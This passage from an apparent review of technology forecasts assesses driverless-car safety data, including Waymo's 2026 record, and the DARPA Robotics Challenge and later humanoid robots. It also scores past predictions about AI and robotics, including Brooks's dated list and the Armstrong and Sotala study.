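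The Google cars also had trained people on board, who prevented some crashes by taking over. Brin's figure of 50,000 miles between safety interventions is more informative. If every intervention prevented a crash, the cars alone would have crashed about five times as often as people. Some interventions were probably unnecessary, so the true rate may have been much lower, but nobody could have known that it was below the human rate.

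Thrun set the standard too low as well. In 2005 he said a car would have to drive 20,000 or 50,000 miles without an accident before people could think about adopting it. An average human driver has about an 82 percent chance of covering 50,000 miles without a crash.

Serious injuries are much rarer than crashes, so it takes far more driving to show that a driverless car causes fewer of them. By Waymo's present figures, human drivers on the same streets would have about one serious-injury crash every 4.7 million miles. A driverless car needs to go 14 million miles without one to show that it is safer. Google's fleet took about three years to cover its first 300,000 miles, and at that pace it would have needed roughly 140 years to cover 14 million. Even one such crash would raise the requirement to about 22 million miles.

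This is the main reason forecasts based on demonstrations were too early. Engineers could make a car drive well for a thousand miles with a few vehicles and a good program. To find out how it behaved over ten million miles, they had to build a large fleet, and they couldn't responsibly remove the drivers until they had reason to expect the cars would drive well over that distance. Simulation and private test tracks helped, but only with situations somebody had thought to include.

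### Waymo in 2026

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to compare their safety with that of human drivers. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271 million miles without a person at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they were in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Waymo gives a reduction of 95 percent, or 55 fewer, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

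Three is a small number, and luck could have lowered it. But if the comparison with human drivers is fair, the figures still give 95 percent confidence that Waymo reduces serious crashes by at least 87 percent. In 2008 Thrun hoped the technology might halve road deaths, so Waymo's results on the streets where it operates look better than he had hoped.

Waymo made the comparison itself, and Quartz (2026) points out that its cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's independent study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million, 68 percent below the human rate. That is a smaller reduction than Waymo reported, but the study counted different kinds of crashes, and both results clearly favor Waymo's cars over human drivers. The evidence on deaths is less certain. Waymo has passed the 240 million miles needed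 to show a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers, but that figure assumed no fatal crashes. Its cars have been involved in at least two, though other drivers seem to have caused both.

These figures come mostly from city streets, and Waymo has had more trouble on motorways. It opened motorway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter), cars had repeatedly driven into active roadworks, and one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped motorway rides across the country, its second halt of the year. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five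 areas where it had offered them as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Fourteen years earlier, Brin's software had handed control to the driver when the car reached roadworks. Roadworks are difficult because cones and temporary signs contradict the map, and every site is different. In 2012 a human driver could take over, but a driverless taxi has only remote staff, who can advise the car but don't steer it.

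Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the motorway incidents. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that the company continued to run on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. Waymo has also issued several safety recalls, including one of 1,212 cars in May 2025, after some had run into gates, chains and similar barriers. Recalling a driverless car often means changing its software, but a software fault can affect every car in the fleet at once, whereas a bad human driver endangers only the people nearby.

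### Which dates were right

The table separates the forecasts by the kind of driving that each one most plausibly describes. Company statements are marked.

| Forecaster | Claim | Date forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Motorways** | | | |
| Thrun, 2007 | Driverless cars on the highway, safer than people by orders of magnitude | 2030 | On motorways from 2025, now paused; safety claim not met |
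| GM, 2008 (company) | Cars on the road with a driverless mode for highways | About 2018 | Hands-free in 2017, but the driver must watch |
| Nissan, 2013 (company) | Several models with Autonomous Drive | 2020 | One hands-free model in 2019; the driver must watch |
| **Service in some places** | | | |
| Urmson, 2007 | Driverless cars on the roads | 2017–2027 | Right: 2020 |
| Brin, 2012 (company) | People able to experience the technology | 2017 | Three years early, unless supervised rides count |
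| Levandowski, 2013 | Google releases the technology in some form | 2018 | Right for supervised rides, over two years early for driverless ones |
| Urmson, 2015 | Real people using test cars on public roads | 2017–2020 | Right: 2017 |
| **Ordinary ownership** | | | |
| Thrun, 2005 | Autonomous cars | About 2035 | Too early to judge |
| Nissan, 2013 (company) | The technology across the whole range | Two vehicle generations | Not met for driverless cars |

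The forecasts for service in a few places were at most about three years too early, a small error compared with those of Simon or Engelberger. Thrun's cautious forecasts were too late for this kind of service. In 2005 he predicted 30 years, which was about 15 too many, and in 2007 he predicted 20, which was about seven too many. Some sceptics had ruled out such service altogether. One reader commenting on Brin's 2012 forecast objected to spending money on something that would "never be as good as a human". The evidence on crashes in the cities where Waymo operates now firmly contradicts that claim.

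GM and Nissan were also wrong about who would buy driverless cars, which arrived as taxis. They had expected to sell them to drivers, and Thrun had looked forward to reading the newspaper while his own car took him to work. A taxi company can spread the cost of expensive sensors over many passengers a day, keep its cars on streets it has mapped, and bring them back to a depot for cleaning and repairs. A private owner would expect the car to work on a holiday in the mountains. Brin came closer when he imagined a car that would drop one person off and then collect another.

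Owners cannot yet send an empty car everywhere a person could drive it. Waymo gives half a million rides a week, fewer than one in 10,000 of the car trips Americans make, and only in areas it has chosen. In 2019, Urmson forecast that driverless cars would be everywhere sometime between 2049 and 2069.

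## The DARPA Robotics Challenge and humanoid robots since

In 2012 DARPA set out to advance emergency robots through a contest, as its races had advanced driverless cars. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest, called the 2011 Fukushima accident "a great inspiration for us". DARPA had sent robots to Japan after the earthquake, but nobody had one that could drive up to a damaged building, go in and shut a valve.

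### Eight tasks and a bad radio link

The DARPA Robotics Challenge ended in June 2015 on a mock disaster site in Pomona, California. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks worth one point each, running on its own batteries and without a safety rope. Pellerin (2015), in *Human-robot Teams Compete June 5 at DARPA Finals*, wrote that the rules required a fallen robot to get up by itself. In practice, a team could send people in to lift it but received a ten-minute penalty.

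The table lists the tasks with the times IEEE Spectrum gave for the winning run by DRC-Hubo, a robot from the South Korean university KAIST.

| Task | DRC-Hubo's time |
|---|---|
| Drive a small utility vehicle past barriers | just over 1 minute |
| Get out of the vehicle | under 4 minutes |
| Open a door and go through it | under 2 minutes |
| Turn a valve | about 3 minutes |
| Cut a hole in a wall with a drill | about 11 minutes |
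| Surprise task: move a plug from one socket to another | 13½ minutes |
| Cross rubble or push through debris | under 5 minutes |
| Climb stairs | under 7 minutes |

The drill and the plug took more than half of the 44 minutes. Both needed a precise grip on a loose object.

The operators worked out of sight of their robots, and DARPA deliberately degraded the radio link between them. One connection stayed on but carried only 9,600 bits a second, so a 100-kilobyte photograph would take more than 80 seconds to send. DARPA kept cutting the faster connection, often for much of a minute. Robohub explained that thick shielding and power cuts had caused similar trouble for the robots at Fukushima. An operator who controlled every movement would have had to stop at each interruption, so the teams had good reason to let a robot open a door by itself.

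DARPA called this arrangement "supervised autonomy" and wanted it to work for supervisors who weren't experts. Pratt thought half or more of the software belonged on the operators' computers, where it helped them see what was going on around the robot.

### From the trials to the finals

At the trials in Florida in December 2013, the robots attempted eight separate tasks, with half an hour for each and a rope to catch them if they fell. Operators controlled the robots remotely much more than they did later. SCHAFT, from a Japanese start-up of the same name, won with 27 of 32 points. Google had just bought the company and withdrew the robot the following June, so it did not compete in the finals.

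DARPA expected 25 teams in Pomona, and 23 competed. Three completed all eight tasks. The times below come from Meghan Rosen's *Humanoid robot tops other bots in defense agency's challenge*, Spice's *CHIMP Completes All Disaster Response Tasks*, and the Bonn team's paper *NimbRo Rescue* (2018).

| Team and robot | How it moved | Points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, DRC-Hubo | Two legs, with wheels at the knees | 8 | 44:28 |
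| IHMC, Running Man (an Atlas) | Two legs | 8 | 50:26 |
| Carnegie Mellon, CHIMP | Four limbs with tracks | 8 | 55:15 |
| Bonn, Momaro | Four legs ending in wheels | 7 | 34 minutes |

Most of the humanoids fell. The only robot that got up again after a fall was CHIMP, which was not two-legged. Pratt's short-term forecast was accurate. A week before the finals, he had said that a substantial fraction of the robots would have difficulty, and that he was "expecting, or hoping at least" that some of the best teams would do most or all of the tasks.

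### Why DRC-Hubo won

DRC-Hubo could walk, or kneel and roll on motorised wheels at its knees. It knelt to open the door and turn the valve, and stood up only for the high socket and the stairs. It could also turn its upper body through 180 degrees, which let it push through the rubble feet first and climb the stairs backwards with its cameras pointed at its feet.

DRC-Hubo's designer, Jun Ho Oh, thought that two-legged walking was "not very stable yet" and that a single mistake could be catastrophic. In Asian Scientist's *HUBO To The Rescue*, he called the wheeled mode faster and more stable. But the Bonn team found that KAIST, though fastest in five tasks, spent longer than its rivals on moving around, because DRC-Hubo needed time to kneel and stand up. KAIST probably won because the wheels kept its robot upright. Wheels and tracks didn't always prevent falls, though. CHIMP fell over on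 its tracks, and DRC-Hubo and Momaro nearly fell.

Momaro, a robot without humanlike legs, came close to winning. Its team had run out of time to develop stair climbing. If Momaro had climbed the stairs in ten minutes, it would have beaten DRC-Hubo.

KAIST had also practised in harder conditions than many of its rivals. It built four robots, which Oh estimated cost $500,000 to $1 million each, and trained outdoors without safety ropes for more than a month. In its practice runs it averaged about 30 minutes for the whole course. Two of the Atlas teams skipped most of the tasks at DARPA's rehearsal because they were so afraid of a fall.

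### Whether operators or machines failed

After the finals, *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collected the teams' explanations of what had gone wrong. Each of the top six teams had made a major operator error that led to a fall, a failed task or a long delay. Atkeson's group found no evidence that robots fell because they moved too fast, and concluded that hurrying mainly worsened the operators' performance.

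The machines failed too. IHMC, MIT and Atkeson's own team, WPI-CMU, had software bugs that extensive testing had missed. The version of HRP-2 entered by Japan's AIST misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres and fell. WPI-CMU's Atlas rarely had both forearms working at once. KAIST had trouble because DARPA's drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with.

Atkeson and colleagues' conclusion that the operators were "the real issue" seems too strong. The teams volunteered their reports, so nobody can calculate what share of the failures was due to human error, and the operators had many chances to make mistakes because the robots left so much to them. On most teams, an operator found the valve or the door handle in the robot's pictures and marked it. The robot then measured the object more exactly and followed a plan written for that one task. It balanced by itself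 and chose its footsteps, which the operator could correct. No robot could have carried out an order such as "turn valve 204" by finding the valve on a map and working out how to turn it.

WPI-CMU got through both days without a fall by making its robot stop when it was about to push itself over. The program estimated the capture point, the place where a falling robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. For a simplified robot whose mass is all at one height, this is

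capture point = *x* + *v* × √(*z* / *g*)

where *x* is the position of the centre of mass, *v* its speed, *z* its height and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. If the centre of mass is one metre high, directly above the ankle, and moving forwards at half a metre a second, the capture point is 16 centimetres in front of the ankle. A robot whose toes reach only 14 centimetres forwards must then take a step.

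Tracking the centre of mass alone warns of a fall too late because it doesn't account for speed. The team also corrected the capture point for outside forces, such as a wall pushing back on the drill. When the corrected point moved too far, the robot froze, giving the operator time to move it back to safety.

None of the teams met DARPA's aim of control by non-experts. The operators had practised for months and still made serious errors. Atkeson and colleagues thought that only CHIMP and their own robot would have been useful on both days if nobody had been able to rescue the robots. They had an obvious interest in praising their own robot, which didn't fall, but they also thought that no robot, including theirs, could have coped with the real Fukushima site.

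### Pratt's explosion and the videos of falls

IEEE Spectrum's compilation of the robots' falls got 1.4 million views in its first month. Sofge (2015), in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, called for another contest with even more falls. Popular Science's *Twilight of the Bipeds* asked whether the event could mean the end of two-legged robots. Knight (2015), in *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge*, took the robots' trouble with a doorknob as a sign of how hard it would be to automate homes and workplaces.

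There were also reasons for optimism. Robohub pointed out that the robots had needed ropes in 2013, and that the videos of falls hid how much the robots had improved in 18 months. It also reported that Pratt expected the contest to bring forward advances that were otherwise 10 to 15 years away. Atkeson and colleagues predicted dramatic improvements if DARPA held more contests like this one, but it didn't, so their forecast can't be tested.

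That summer, Pratt (2015) also made a much bigger forecast in *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?* About half a billion years ago, animals rapidly became far more varied, perhaps because they had evolved vision, and Pratt thought robots might soon diversify in the same way. Computing, data storage and wireless communication were improving exponentially, and batteries, power electronics and design tools were improving too. Two newer methods could build on these trends: deep learning, which uses large neural networks, and cloud robotics, in which robots share what they learn over the internet.

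One problem stood in the way, which Pratt called "generalizable knowledge representation". A robot that has learned to open one door has to store what it learned in a form that helps it open a different door. As Afflictor noted in *Is A Cambrian Explosion Coming For Robotics?*, the forecast depended on solving this problem.

### Learning to walk in simulation

For several years, the people who doubted legged robots seemed to be right. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) describes 33 timed runs by a humanoid that NASA had built for the DARPA contest. The robot succeeded in 19, fell in 10, and got its legs into an unrecoverable position in four. Even in the best run, it spent half the time standing still while it waited for its operator.

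In November 2022 teams took remotely operated robots to the finals of another contest, the Avatar XPRIZE. *Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing* (2023) reports that the only humanoids that did not fall were those with wheels instead of legs.

By then, reinforcement learning was already working as another way of programming legs. In 2021 Cassie, a pair of robot legs at Oregon State University, covered five kilometres outdoors in 53 minutes, with two falls, using a program that had learned to run in simulation. The method trains a neural network on thousands of simulated copies of the robot at once. The network receives the joint angles and the tilt of the body and sends commands to the motors. Training rewards it for moving at the requested speed and penalises it for falling.

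A network trained on one idealised simulation tends to fail on a real robot. Atkeson and colleagues had listed the reasons, including friction, dust, delays, worn joints and leaking hydraulic oil, and doubted that more tests in simulation would have helped them much. Engineers now vary the weight, friction, delays and motor strength from one simulated robot to the next. The network has to learn a way of walking that works for all of them, and the real robot's properties are then likely to be within the range used in training.

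Electric motors also replaced hydraulics. Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic Atlas in 2024 and introduced an electric one. DRC-Hubo was already electric in 2015, with fans that let its motors take three to four times their rated current. Prices have fallen far since then. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* forecasts shipments of nearly 60,000 humanoids and revenue of about $1.6 billion for 2026, or roughly $27,000 per robot.

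A humanoid won Beijing's first half-marathon for robots in April 2025 in two hours and 40 minutes. A year later, Honor's robot finished in a little over 50 minutes, less time than Cassie had taken to run a quarter of the distance. A road is much easier than tilted cinder blocks, so the races don't prove that a humanoid could cross a collapsed building. But the observers who thought in 2015 that legs might have no future clearly expected too little. Oh was more careful, saying only that walking was not stable "yet".

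Pratt estimated that without the contest, the advances would have taken 10 to 15 years, arriving between about 2025 and 2030. Companies began selling walking humanoids in large numbers in about 2025, so for walking, his estimate was about right and the contest seems to have saved little time. Humanoids still don't do emergency work. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi has used Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot for inspections there.

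### Learning to handle objects

Robot hands had very different results at the Avatar XPRIZE, where the operators were judges who had only a short training session with each robot. The winner, again from Bonn, completed all ten tasks in less than six minutes, according to *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (2024). Many teams still found one of the tasks, using a drill, hard. The times aren't directly comparable with those in Pomona because the radio link was much better, but robot arms could clearly do a lot when a person did the seeing and deciding.

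Companies now record people teleoperating robots and train robots on the recordings. They usually use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera pictures and an instruction such as "put the box on the shelf" and produces a short series of arm movements. Engineers often start with a network already trained on pictures and text from the internet. A person then teleoperates a robot through the task many times, and training adjusts the network until it produces similar movements from similar pictures.

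Videos of people working are much more plentiful, but they contain no motor commands. Engineers can use them to train a world model, which predicts what the camera will see next. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, describes combining world models with vision-language-action models as the emerging approach, because vision-language-action models are weak at learning physical rules.

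This is partly the solution Pratt was waiting for, since one network can learn many tasks and apply some of what it learned to new objects. Reliability is harder to achieve. A network that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 20-step job only about 82 percent of the time, unless it can detect and correct its mistakes. It may have few examples of how to recover, because the people who recorded the demonstrations mostly did the job properly.

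### Humanoids at work in 2026

Estimates of how many humanoids manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports figures from IDC, another market research firm. The highest estimate comes from the head of a Chinese industry body, quoted in 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

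| Source of estimate | All humanoids | From AgiBot, the largest maker |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | about 8,400 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | about 9,700 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 |
| Chinese industry body | over 40,000, from China alone | – |

About 22,000 is a reasonable estimate, because the three research firms roughly agree and the industry body has more reason to prefer a high number. Eastmoney's *今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's count had passed 38,000 by the end of September. American makers were far behind in 2025, when Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred robots or fewer, according to Fortune (2026).

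Shipment figures are a poor measure of how much work robots do. By Counterpoint's count, more than 60 percent of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. About 19 percent were used to greet and serve people in places such as shops. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots. Many of these were in trials, and some were on wheels, the compromise that won in Pomona and that factories often choose.

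Some of the trials are becoming regular work. AgiBot has groups of robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. Galbot has tested a wheeled robot on the battery maker CATL's production lines, and says its robots sort medicines in nearly 100 pharmacies, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026).

Companies rarely publish how long their robots work without help, but Figure has released partial data. In November 2025 it reported that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded over 90,000 metal parts for welding. That is about six months of ten-hour weekday shifts, and Moravec thought a commercial robot had to run for six months without serious trouble. But Figure did not report the total number of times people had to step in. The forearm was the part that failed most,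 as on WPI-CMU's Atlas.

People still control many humanoids at least some of the time. Humanoids in centres that collect robot training data need operators because the operators' movements are the data. Humanoids that perform often follow a routine or are remotely controlled, and an employee takes over unfamiliar chores for home robots such as Neo. In an interview with Deccan Herald, Rodney Brooks doubted that general-purpose humanoids would enter homes soon.

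Forecasters still expect factory work to become the main use of humanoid robots quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicted that more than 100,000 humanoids would be in place by 2027, and that logistics, manufacturing and car making would account for 72 percent of that year's installations. The total looks easy to reach at the present rate, but the 72 percent share seems much too optimistic, because it would require the current share of about 18 percent to quadruple in little more than a year.

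Pratt was right about the methods, and the number and variety of robots are growing about as fast as his comparison suggested. His forecast was too optimistic if it meant that robots would soon be able to handle almost anything. Knight's warning about the doorknob has proved more accurate. A robot in 2026 may well understand an order to turn valve 204, but no maker has shown that its humanoid can reliably find the valve in an unfamiliar building and turn it without help.

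## Reviews of the forecasting record

Pratt and Knight drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same contest, and both were partly right. Comparing two forecasters can't show whether experts are usually too hopeful. A few people have instead examined many forecasts together, or scored one person's forecasts year after year.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had found them by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. If a forecaster dated only something slightly weaker or stronger than human intelligence,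 Armstrong used that date unchanged.

Of the 95 dates, 34 fell between 16 and 25 years after the forecast. A cynical explanation is that 20 years is soon enough to make the work seem important and late enough to spare the forecaster embarrassment. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster only weak evidence for this explanation. They also tested a popular joke that researchers expect AI just in time to save them from dying, but only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

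Their best-known finding is that experts did no better than non-experts. The dates in 62 expert forecasts were spread out in almost the same way as those in 33 non-expert forecasts and in 15 older forecasts that had already failed.

This comparison could show at most that experts and non-experts made similar guesses. It could not show which group was more accurate. Nobody had built a human-level AI by 2012, so every forecast that had come due was wrong.

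The data also did not support the comparison between experts and non-experts. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date, in which 62 entries read "expert authority". An expert who used a model instead of intuition would have been counted as a non-expert. Both men agreed that this was a mistake. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, people working specifically on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. The mistake does not affect the cluster of forecasts at 16 to 25 years, which doesn't depend on the misused column.

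The paper's theoretical argument holds up better. Experts tend to judge well when they do similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and people who forecast human-level AI can do neither. Armstrong and Sotala also separate "grind", which takes a lot of work and money, from insight, which takes a new idea. Grind is fairly predictable, but they ask how anyone could estimate when an insight will come, such as a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859. They complain that many forecasters predict AI's arrival from the growth of computing power without showing that AI needs no new insights. Moravec's record fits this distinction well. He was about right on the price of computing, which depended on grind, and too early on household chores, which needed ideas he didn't have.

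### Where the collected forecasts came from

Muehlhauser examined a later version of the same collection, with 65 forecasts by individuals, and found that most came from a few groups:

- 5 from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971
- 18 from futurists who knew one another, mostly through 1990s mailing lists
- 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012
- 29 from others

These add up to 75. He also puts the first three groups at about 70 percent of the total, so the last figure should probably be 19.

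The searchers worked for the Singularity Institute, which had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. They may simply have found the forecasts that circulated among people they knew. Muehlhauser found several suitable forecasts that they had missed. He also warned that they had compiled much of the collection without seeing the original sources, which on this subject often differ from later accounts.

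Neither study counts how many of its forecasts concern robots. Both cover predictions of when human-level intelligence will arrive, so a forecast of a robot servant or a driverless car wouldn't normally qualify. The later collection contains only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992. Moravec made two of them, but he based both on computing power. The studies therefore reveal very little about roboticists like Engelberger.

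Muehlhauser also read several histories of AI and concluded that hype about human-level machines peaked between 1956 and 1973. Investors became excited again in the early 1980s, but mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. One saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. At a 1984 panel, senior researchers who were worried about inflated expectations warned of an "AI winter". So the common story that AI researchers kept promising humanlike minds every decade or so is exaggerated, though it is closer to the truth for robots. Engelberger was promising a household servant in 1988, long after most AI researchers had become cautious.

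Some early forecasts were indeed too optimistic. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that if anyone built a really useful artificial brain within a century, it would take between about 13 and 30 years. In 1962 he expected machines to surpass people by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. Good thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the potential of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would then cost many times as much, and a "baby Newton" only slightly more than that. Moravec later expected his own lizardlike robot to take 30 years to develop into a humanlike one.

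Other well-known examples are less reliable. Armstrong and Sotala cite the 1970 *Life* article, with its disputed Minsky quotation, to illustrate the view that AI was imminent.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, may have been the most perceptive early researcher. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns might require a new type of computer in which no single component had a simple, easily described job. This is a fairly good description of the neural networks that eventually worked. But Shannon gave no date, so his suggestion can't be included in a collection of dated forecasts.

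Muehlhauser wondered whether he would have believed the optimists at the time. He thought he might have believed them after less than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon after more than 40. He admitted that he couldn't really know, because he had read the arguments with 50 years of hindsight.

### Brooks's dated list

Rodney Brooks, the co-founder of iRobot, has left a much better record of his predictions than most sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to score them every January until 2050, when he will be 95. On his list, "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2040" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, or not before 2050.

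The table lists some of the main entries and their outcomes. It draws on Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) and on another review he published last summer, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026).

| Prediction | Date | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| The "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Language models, in 2023 by his count |
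| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Five cities in 2025, with ten planned for 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within an area | NET 2032 | San Francisco by 2024, with remote human help |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Below 8.5% in 2025 |
| Robot gets around almost any US home, in a laboratory demonstration | NET 2026 | Not yet |
| Robot helps old people with several physical tasks | NET 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one |
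| Robot carries a parcel from a vehicle into a house | Demonstration NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | No convincing demonstration |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Not yet |

Many readers considered him very pessimistic in 2018, but he now thinks he was slightly too optimistic overall. He compares his record with 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

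Brooks's format makes a good score easier, though. Of the 32 entries on cars, robots and AI, only six include a BY date. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes early, so a forecaster could get a nearly perfect record by giving 2100 as the earliest date for everything. Brooks marks his prediction about care for the elderly as correct even though he now expects such robots to be "much, much further away" than 2028. The predictions were still useful in 2018 because companies were promising many of these things sooner, and he was right to doubt their promises about household robots.

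### Disputes about the scores

Driverless taxis are the main case in which progress was faster than Brooks predicted. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like the one he had ruled out before 2032, "8 years earlier than I predicted". He put this in a category he calls "hemming and hawing" rather than marking it as a simple error. The category is for cases where people think a technology has arrived but human helpers are still making up for what it can't do.

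Brooks has good evidence that Waymo's cars need help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights. Some cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked the streets. On another occasion, Brooks stood in front of a Waymo car three times to stop it squeezing past a lorry that was unloading outside his house. It finally turned around, and he suspects that someone at Waymo intervened. He also complains that the cars rarely drop him at his door.

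This is a fair criticism of companies that promised cars needing no help, but a weaker defence of Brooks's own prediction. The staff advise the cars but don't drive them, and a passenger can cross San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. By the ordinary meaning of "driverless taxi", he was about eight years too pessimistic.

Brooks has since relaxed his definition. In last summer's review, he allowed taxis with remote helpers to count towards the 50 cities, which made that prediction harder to get right. He still called it correct 18 months early, because Waymo would have to go from ten cities to 50 in 2027 alone. That judgment seems safe, but the 2032 prediction would be clearly wrong under the same definition.

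Brooks also scores his prediction about the "next big thing" generously. He had said it would go beyond deep learning and grow out of research already published. Language models did grow out of a 2017 paper, but they are a form of deep learning, and Brooks himself describes them as the same sort of network with many more layers. He admits that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models. At the start of 2023, he still expected it to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

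He may have judged his prediction about conversational programs too harshly. He had predicted that by 2025 people would be using a program that kept track of long-term context and didn't fall into obvious repeated patterns. In January 2026 he called this too optimistic, because language models have access only to the text in their current context and would need another kind of memory. But ChatGPT has been able to store information from earlier conversations since 2024. This isn't the same as a friend's memory, but the prediction as he worded it has arguably come true.

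### Whether humanoids can learn dexterity

In September 2025 Brooks published the essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. As he later summarised it, companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. He also suspects, with less certainty, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

He objects that companies train humanoids as though they were video game characters, relying mostly on what a robot can see, while skilled handling depends on forces. He has used two terms for this difference since 1991. A robot is "situated" if it responds to what is happening around it, and "embodied" if its own body's forces and movements are part of the task. A talking robot face that reacts to people is situated but hardly embodied. A robot that is thrown into the air and moves its limbs to stop spinning is embodied, but it isn't situated if it senses only its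 own motion. A robot that helps an old person out of bed has to be both situated and embodied.

Suction grippers support his argument. They have become much better at picking objects from a jumbled pile, while robot fingers have improved very slowly. The rubber cup bends to fit the object and suction holds it, so the program only has to choose where to put the cup, which it can do from a picture. Fingers need continual small adjustments that a camera can't easily guide.

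He also thinks walking humanoids are unsafe near people. He writes that the danger grows with roughly the cube of the robot's weight, but he probably meant height, since a robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much. A light robot is less dangerous, but it can't hold up an adult who is about to fall.

Some people who build humanoids agree with part of this. Brooks quotes Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, as calling humanoids the right idea with inadequate technology. Dogrusoz compared them to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s. The comparison is also hopeful, because Apple later sold billions of iPhones.

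The builders' best reply is to point to what their robots have done. In January 2026 Brooks listed a dozen reasons for disbelieving humanoid companies, including that the robots had done no practical work, ran for only minutes and couldn't get up after a fall. By then Figure's robots had spent months loading parts at BMW. 1X says Neo's battery lasts about four hours, and a prototype of HRP-2 got up from the floor in 2002. Brooks was therefore wrong about some details, but loading similar metal parts into the same machine all day takes much less dexterity than he was writing about.

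His emphasis on touch also has a weakness. People tidied a living room by remotely controlling PR1, a robot with only simple grippers and little or no sense of touch. Since they could do this through a camera, missing touch data can't be the only reason that robots fail at simple chores, though it may well explain why they can't find a key in a pocket.

### How the records mislead

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks 12 of the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By August it had settled five, and only one was right. Its compilers picked the predictions for being loud, so this result doesn't show how accurate AI forecasts are in general. Surveys avoid this problem by asking everyone the same questions, and the forecasts in the 2016 survey that Levermore checked were about right overall.

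A forecasting record also leaves out predictions the forecaster decided not to publish. In 2018 Brooks nearly predicted the date when Bitcoin, then worth around $13,000, would fall to $200. He dropped the idea because he knew nothing about the subject. That was sensible, but it also kept what would probably have been a bad miss off his list.

Vague forecasts persist because nobody can score them. In 2025 Brooks added a prediction that robots' dexterity would "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he allowed that it might improve markedly before then. Two honest judges could easily disagree about whether a robot's dexterity fits that description. He also expects companies to give their robots wheels and simple grippers and still call them humanoids, which would let the optimists claim success too.

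The timing of a review also affects which forecasts it can judge. A forecast for 2020 can be judged in 2020, but one for 2060 stays open for decades unless the event happens early. Early reviews therefore contain many failed forecasts by people who expected rapid progress.

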